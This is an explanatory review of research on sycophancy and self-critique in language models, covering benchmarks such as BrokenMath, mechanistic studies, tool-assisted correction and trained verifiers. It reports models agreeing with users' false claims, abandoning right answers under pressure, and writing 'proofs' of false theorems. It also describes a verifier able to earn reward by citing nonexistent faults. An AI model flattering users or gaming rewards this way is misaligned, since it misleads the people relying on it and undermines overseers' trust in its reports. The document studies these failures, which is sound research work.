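*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues distinguished. A model may adjust its feedback to suit the user, give in when asked "Are you sure?", adopt an answer the user suggests, or repeat the user's mistakes. Only the "Are you sure?" kind involves a model reconsidering its own answer. Most research on sycophancy concerns users' claims, so its results may not apply to self-critique.

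### Agreement with a user's false claim

Models defer to users more on questions they would have got wrong anyway. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked six models about 3,000 questions on maths, general knowledge and common misconceptions, then repeated each question with a suggested answer from either the user or "a Stanford professor". The suggestion was always wrong and different from the model's first answer. The table shows how often models adopted the user's suggestion, by whether their first answer had been right and whether they reasoned before answering.

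| Model | No reasoning: first answer right | No reasoning: first answer wrong | Reasoning: first answer right | Reasoning: first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 25% | 17% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 43% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 61% | 24% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 73% | 25% | 35% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 13% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 54% | 8% | 20% |

Counting the professor's suggestions, the rate was higher after a wrong first answer in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was GPT-3.5 when it reasoned about the professor's suggestion. Reasoning made five of the models less likely to follow the user but roughly doubled the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

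Feng and colleagues suggest that models are easier to sway when they lack confidence. That fits the idea that models rely more on bias when they lack knowledge, but instability could explain part of the difference. A model that is guessing may change its answer whenever the prompt changes, and will sometimes pick the suggested option by chance. Replacing the suggestion with an irrelevant sentence would show how often this happens.

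*BrokenMath* tests stronger models on harder material. Petrov and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false theorems. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then checked and refined them, which left 504. One original problem asks for all functions with a certain property, and its false version asks for a proof that some nonzero function has that property, although no such function exists. A response counts as sycophantic if the model misses the flaw and writes a "proof".

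Of the ten models tested in 2025, GPT-5 did best, but it still "proved" 29% of the false theorems. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst, at 70%. On the problems that required a full proof, every model was more likely to accept the false version if it had failed to solve the original. GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it had solved the original and 47.7% when it had not. But for gpt-oss-120B, the difference was less than one percentage point (42.4% and 43.2%).

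Petrov and colleagues call all these responses sycophantic, but a model that fails to notice the flaw may be ignorant rather than sycophantic. The 21.5% is better evidence of something besides ignorance, because in those cases GPT-5 could prove the true theorem and still argued for a false version. Even then, it may have trusted the request and not looked for a flaw.

The wording of the request strongly affects sycophancy. When DeepSeek V3.1 was prompted to check whether the problem was correct before solving it, its sycophancy rate fell by 34 points. Most of the improvement came from responses in which the model worked out the intended theorem and proved that instead, often without mentioning the mistake, so it was not just rejecting more theorems indiscriminately. It could therefore repair many of the statements it had previously accepted.

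### What happens inside a model when it agrees

A model can agree with a true claim and a false one in the same words while processing them differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared models' internal states during genuine and sycophantic agreement. The two looked almost identical in the early layers of Qwen3-30B but had separated by the middle layers. Adding the pattern for sycophantic agreement to the model's internal states made it agree with more false claims, with little effect on its agreement with true ones.

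So at least in these cases, sycophantic agreement is more than an overactive tendency to agree. But this result depends on filtering for facts the model knows. A model can't treat false claims differently from true ones without some information about which is which, and it has no such information about a fact it has never learned.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models detect a user's error and then agree with it. Pandey studied attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text, in twelve open models. Many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements in isolation also did so when a user pressed the model to agree. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but hardly changed the model's accuracy in judging isolated statements (69% and 70%). The shared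 heads therefore seem to limit sycophancy without being necessary for judging facts.

The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The signal is an average over many questions, so it does not show that a model notices every error it agrees with. Gemma was about 70% accurate on isolated statements, so it presumably missed many errors. Chen and colleagues add that Pandey found the heads by comparing correct and incorrect opinions, so the heads probably reflect whether a claim is true rather than what the user believes.

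Chen and colleagues traced the user's opinion through language models, using questions that the models answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong option. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to influence the output around layer 12, several layers before the model retrieved an answer. A few early attention heads carried the opinion, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it.

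"Are you sure?" worked differently. Only four of the ten most influential heads were the same, and several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original, correct answer. A request to review an answer usually proposes no alternative, so self-critique may have more in common internally with "Are you sure?" than with a user's stated opinion. However, Chen and colleagues did not test self-critique, and their three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

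### When the answer is the model's own

Lee's experiment on challenges from users comes closer to self-critique. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions, and a user replied to every answer, right or wrong, with only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply of limited length before choosing a final answer. The table gives results for three of the models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on the ARC science questions.

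| Model and test | Reply limit | Loss rate (k) | Correction rate (c) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
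| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU when it had room for a full reply, compared with 12.3% when a length limit cut most replies short. It also abandoned slightly more right answers, but the corrections outnumbered these losses, so its accuracy rose overall. The same model would have looked merely sycophantic in a test that allowed only short replies or counted only abandoned right answers.

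If Qwen3-4B had switched randomly between the four options, its correction rate would have been a third of its loss rate, but it was more than three times as high. So the model must have had relevant knowledge that it did not use in its first answer.

The challenge may explain little of the improvement, though. Lee collected each first answer immediately after the question, before the model could reason. The long reply was therefore the model's first chance to work on the problem, and it might have done just as well if it had been given the same room to reason before its first answer. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, this is an unfair test of self-correction.

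Uncertainty does not fully explain why models gave up right answers, since Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%. Models can also concede without changing their answers. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers.

In a version of the test without reasoning, Lee also altered Qwen3-4B's internal states to try to remove its tendency to give way. The strongest setting reduced the loss rate from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5% and accuracy did not change. As with the two ignorant critics, changing the bias did not help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

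Models also seem to accept some false statements more readily when the statements appear to be their own. Petrov and colleagues asked models to invent a theorem, replaced the response with a false theorem from *BrokenMath*, and then asked for a proof. Models "proved" the false theorems more often than when the user had supplied them, by up to 15.6 points. The user still asked for a proof, so this effect is in addition to any deference.

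Model-written text can also persuade models when it is attributed to someone else. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave models 20 counterintuitive probability problems, each with a wrong answer that the user supposedly believed. The wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by 11% in relative terms, and adding invented reasons for it reduced accuracy by 7%. Accuracy fell by 34% when the user's supposed view was a wrong solution that one of the models had actually produced.

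The user was equally insistent in all three versions, so deference alone is unlikely to explain the larger fall. A model's own mistaken reasoning may be more convincing than an imitation of human error, and a model always reads its own reasoning when it critiques itself. The test used only 20 problems, and the wrong answers could differ between versions, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact figures.

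*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between a user's text and a model's own, by inserting the same error into either the user's message or the model's unfinished response. In the simplest case, the text asks for 1 + 1 and gives the answer as 3.

Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. Tsui's 14 models, which had no training in long reasoning, had an average blind spot of 64.5%. This is not the percentage of their own errors that they failed to correct. The blind spot was small, and sometimes negative, in reasoning models.

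These results suggest that deference to users is not the main cause of the failures. If it were, models should have corrected users' errors less often than their own, but they corrected users' errors more often. Ignorance cannot explain the difference either, because the errors were identical.

Models' preference for their own text fits better, and their training could explain it. Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. As evidence, training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most of those examples weren't about maths, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts.

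The experiment doesn't show how much sycophancy matters when someone explicitly asks for a critique, because Tsui's models were continuing a response and had not been asked to review it. The user's errors also came without any pressure to agree, unlike the suggestions that Feng and colleagues used. Text in the user's message always comes from an earlier turn, so the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears.

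Results on inserted errors are also weak evidence of how often models could catch the mistakes they really make. Tsui therefore took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's errors. Even then, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, since a model can miss an error it is able to recognise.

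## What happens when the missing knowledge is supplied

If self-critique fails because a model lacks knowledge, supplying that knowledge should help, while having the model check again without it should not. The most direct test is to give the critic the correct answer, which reduces marking to little more than comparing two texts. Goloburda and colleagues did this when they used a language model to mark other models' answers. Its marks agreed with a person's on 98.0% of answers to questions with one right answer, and on 99.3% where several answers were acceptable.

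Supplying less information is a better test, because the critic still has something to work out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models repair planted errors and varied how much the feedback revealed. The table shows the share of errors the models fixed.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
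| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra piece of information helped, as the diagnosis predicts. But about a third of Qwen's 32-point gain came from telling it only that there was a problem with the answer, which gave it no information about the subject. Qwen probably already had the knowledge to fix those errors and only had to be told that something was wrong.

### Looking things up

A search engine can supply a missing fact. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compared the same critique loop with and without one. The model first answers from memory. Then, for up to three rounds, it writes search queries about its answer, reads up to 400 characters from the top result, and criticises and revises the answer. Without search, the model gets the same prompt but makes up the evidence itself. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions from each of three sets.

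| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| ChatGPT | TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| ChatGPT | HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | AmbigNQ | 44.2% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | TriviaQA | 67.4% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | HotpotQA | 33.7% | 34.9% | 38.7% |

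Search improved the result in all six cases, while revision without it did little except for ChatGPT on AmbigNQ. The comparison is still unfair by Kamoi and colleagues' standard, because the model could have searched before answering. Gou and colleagues also tested ReAct, which does search before answering, and it scored lower than critique with search in every case. But ReAct wasn't a strong baseline, since it did worse on TriviaQA than answering from memory.

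Searching supplies knowledge only if it finds the right document. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents on a search index from which every document supporting the correct answer had been removed, leaving only irrelevant or misleadingly similar ones. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly from memory within four attempts, but only 8.0% when it could search this index. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. Some agents may have admitted that they found no support and given no answer, which would also lower the score. But if they dropped right answers because the search found nothing useful, they treated a failed search as evidence against what they had learned.

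A critic can help here by judging the documents instead of the answer. In *Critic-R* (2026), a separate model decides whether the retrieved text is adequate and rewrites the search query if it is not. Every critic tested improved question answering compared with using no critic. This critic can judge whether a passage answers a question mostly from the passage itself, so it needs to recall much less than one that judges a date from memory.

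Tie and colleagues compared correction with and without outside resources. Both produced gains on average, but the gains were steadier with outside resources.

### Running code and checking proofs

Running a program shows the critic what the program does, so the critic doesn't have to predict it. Gou and colleagues had models solve maths problems by writing short programs, then revise them with or without seeing the error messages and results. On problems about tables of data, revision raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 75% to 87% without this output and to 89% with it. Most of the improvement therefore needed no new information, perhaps because a maths problem already includes the facts needed to solve it. Revising without the output did not always help, however. On GSM8K school maths, it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy from 70.1% to 68.3%, while revising with the output raised it to 72.2%.

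Tools also help models judge other models' work, though unevenly. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports the largest gains on advanced programming, smaller ones on long factual answers, and mixed results on advanced maths.

A tool that guides critique can make the critique look better than it is if the tool also scores the result. Gou and colleagues used Perspective, a program that rates how toxic a text is, to guide revisions of ChatGPT's writing. The chance that a prompt led to toxic text fell from 19% to 4%, whereas critique without the tool raised it to 22%. But Perspective also supplied the final scores, so the model was revising its text with feedback from the same program that would grade it.

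In formal proof checking, a program decides whether a proof is valid, so the solver doesn't have to. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude and is 17 million lines long. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only the code because written versions exceeded 250,000 pages.

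A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), without anyone having to trust Claude's opinion of it or even understand it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that the proof was of exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that an independent kernel also checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. These programs contain no expertise in number theory, so the solver had to write out the argument in enough detail that checking it required only the rules, as with a completed sudoku.

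Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. If it doesn't, the proof can be valid and the paper still wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In a collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

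The checker may also contain mistakes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents were very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers responded by adding alternative kernels, including one with a formal proof of consistency, so that several kernels unlikely to share a bug can check the same proof.

### Feedback that models do not use

Accurate outside information does not always lead to a correct answer. *AhaPro* (2026), a test based on rebus puzzles, notes that a model that has detected a conflict in its reasoning may still fail to find a better idea, or may find one and not adopt it. Missing knowledge could explain the first failure but not the second.

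*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave solver models feedback on their wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer and, on five of the nine tasks, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view.

The feedback helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME 2024 maths competition, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But every solver levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The best models ended 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on the GPQA science questions.

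Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten attempts. In 63% to 100% of these errors, depending on which of four tasks was tested, Claude had received clear, accurate feedback but failed to act on it. Most of the others involved faulty feedback. People who labelled a sample of the errors agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

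Some of this resistance could still come from ignorance. A model that never learned when Dorothy Hodgkin won her Nobel Prize has to guess again if it is told only that the year was later than 1962. But ignorance is a poor explanation on four-option MMLU questions, where a model could reach the right answer by the fourth attempt just by eliminating wrong options. The models often returned to the same one or two options, even after being told they were wrong.

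Jiang and colleagues could not find the cause of this resistance. It was not linked to how confident the model had been, how well known the subject was, or how many steps the problem took, and different models got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed helped, but the models still fell short of their targets.

Small models have trouble writing useful feedback even when they can see the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own faulty reasoning and the correct answer, and asked for a hint that did not reveal the answer. Trying again with the hint raised accuracy by only 4.4% on average. Only wrong answers got another attempt, so a retry without a hint might have raised accuracy just as much.

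### Asking a different model

Another model can supply missing knowledge only if it has learned something that the solver has not. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on errors that a model could fix with feedback but not without it. A judge saw the revisions made with and without feedback and was asked to pick the fixed one or call a tie. Qwen3-8B picked the fixed version of its own work 67.6% of the time, and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro picked it 80.8% of the time. On revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Flash itself (54.6% and 54.4%).

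Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the smaller difference in ability between the two Gemini models. Errors that were hard for Flash were also hard for Pro. The models also come from the same family, and Lu and colleagues found that checking helps most when the two models come from different families.

Sometimes no available model has the missing knowledge. The Polish legal exam described in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* included writing a judgment, on which GPT-4.1 scored 37 points out of 100, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. A language model also graded the exam poorly, so adding another language model as a reviewer would have been little help.

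Consulting more copies of one model can make an error harder to correct. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to a question whenever it gets it wrong. The table shows the chance that a majority vote is right.

| Copies voting | Question the model usually gets right | Question the model usually gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
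| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

Voting strengthens the answer a model already gives most often, so it removes occasional slips but reinforces misconceptions. A near-unanimous vote for a wrong answer then looks like strong evidence. Voting across different models has much the same problem if they have all learned the same myth. Discussion can make it worse, because models may give up right answers when others disagree, as they did in Hu's experiments.

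### Training a model to check its work

Training can improve a critic before the loop begins, but it isn't obvious whether the training adds knowledge or teaches the model to use what it has. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models on maths problems. One version practised solving the problems and the other practised judging its own solutions, both with rewards based on an answer key. The table shows how accurately each version judged another model's solutions and how many problems it solved across six tests.

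| Model size | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to check | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained only to check answers solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check answers. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but training the 7B model to solve problems improved its judging almost as much as training it to check answers did.

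The gains probably come mostly from better use of existing knowledge. Training on checking excluded any problem that the model failed on every attempt, so the model got no practice on problems entirely beyond it, and it was tested on different problems. The answer key did supply outside information, but the part that carries over to new problems is a general sense of which arguments tend to fail. A model can generalise much less from facts. If it learns that Hodgkin did not win the Nobel Prize in 1962, it can infer almost nothing about when other chemists won.

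A better procedure can help even without training. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a faulty step can look reasonable until a later step depends on it. Its method checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and can support the next, then traces any inconsistency back to its likely source. The paper reports that the method located first errors better than strong existing methods, although it gives the model no new information about the problem.

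Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for whole proofs, where comparing final answers is not enough. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as sound, slightly flawed or fundamentally flawed, and the verifier learned to predict those scores. But it could earn full reward for giving a bad proof a low score while citing faults that did not exist, so Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the cited faults were real. With this check, the average quality of the verifier's critiques, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before.

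When the model that wrote the proofs was asked to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then rewarded it for accurate self-assessment as well as for good proofs, so it received a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it. The finished model wrote and checked its own proofs, and experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps.

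This is strong evidence that self-critique can work on hard problems, but the model had received outside help earlier. The experts' scores had taught it a standard for complete proofs, which it could apply to problems the experts had never seen.

### When a model should decline to judge

Shao and colleagues used models to label new proofs for training. If reviewers raised objections that the second check did not sufficiently confirm, the system discarded the proof or sent it to an expert, so it could abstain instead of judging every proof right or wrong.

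The best choice depends on the probability *p* that the answer is right and on the costs of mistakes. Let A be the cost of accepting a wrong answer, R the cost of rejecting a right one, and H the cost of abstaining, such as an expert's time. On average, accepting costs (1 − *p*)A and rejecting costs *p*R. Abstaining is cheapest when H is below both, which means

H/R < *p* < 1 − H/A.

If A is 10, R is 5 and H is 1, the verifier should accept answers that are more than 90% likely to be right, reject those below 20%, and abstain in between. A critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones should give every answer a probability equal to the solver's overall accuracy. If that accuracy is 30%, the critic should always abstain. The rule works only if the model's probabilities are realistic, so poor self-knowledge limits abstention as much as it limits Hu's filters for bad revisions.

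Human graders can often abstain even when models cannot. Annotators working for Don-Yehiya and colleagues labelled 16 of 110 repaired answers as too unfamiliar to judge, whereas the model comparing two revisions could only choose one or call a tie. In *Judging the Judges*, human graders who lacked the necessary knowledge could write "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", which sent the answer for further review.

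Current models seem to abstain too rarely when they judge. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, no model declined to give a verdict, even on obscure lottery draws.

A model could use contradictions between its verdicts to decide when to abstain. In the dispute between Alice and Bob over a basketball score, GPT 5.4 could abstain whenever it accepted both scores or rejected both. If its two verdicts were independent, it would still decide 73% of games and be right on about 97% of those. Without independence, its accuracy on the games it decided could be anywhere from 87% to 100%. A model reviewing its own answer usually has only one candidate, so it would first have to propose a plausible alternative and judge that too.
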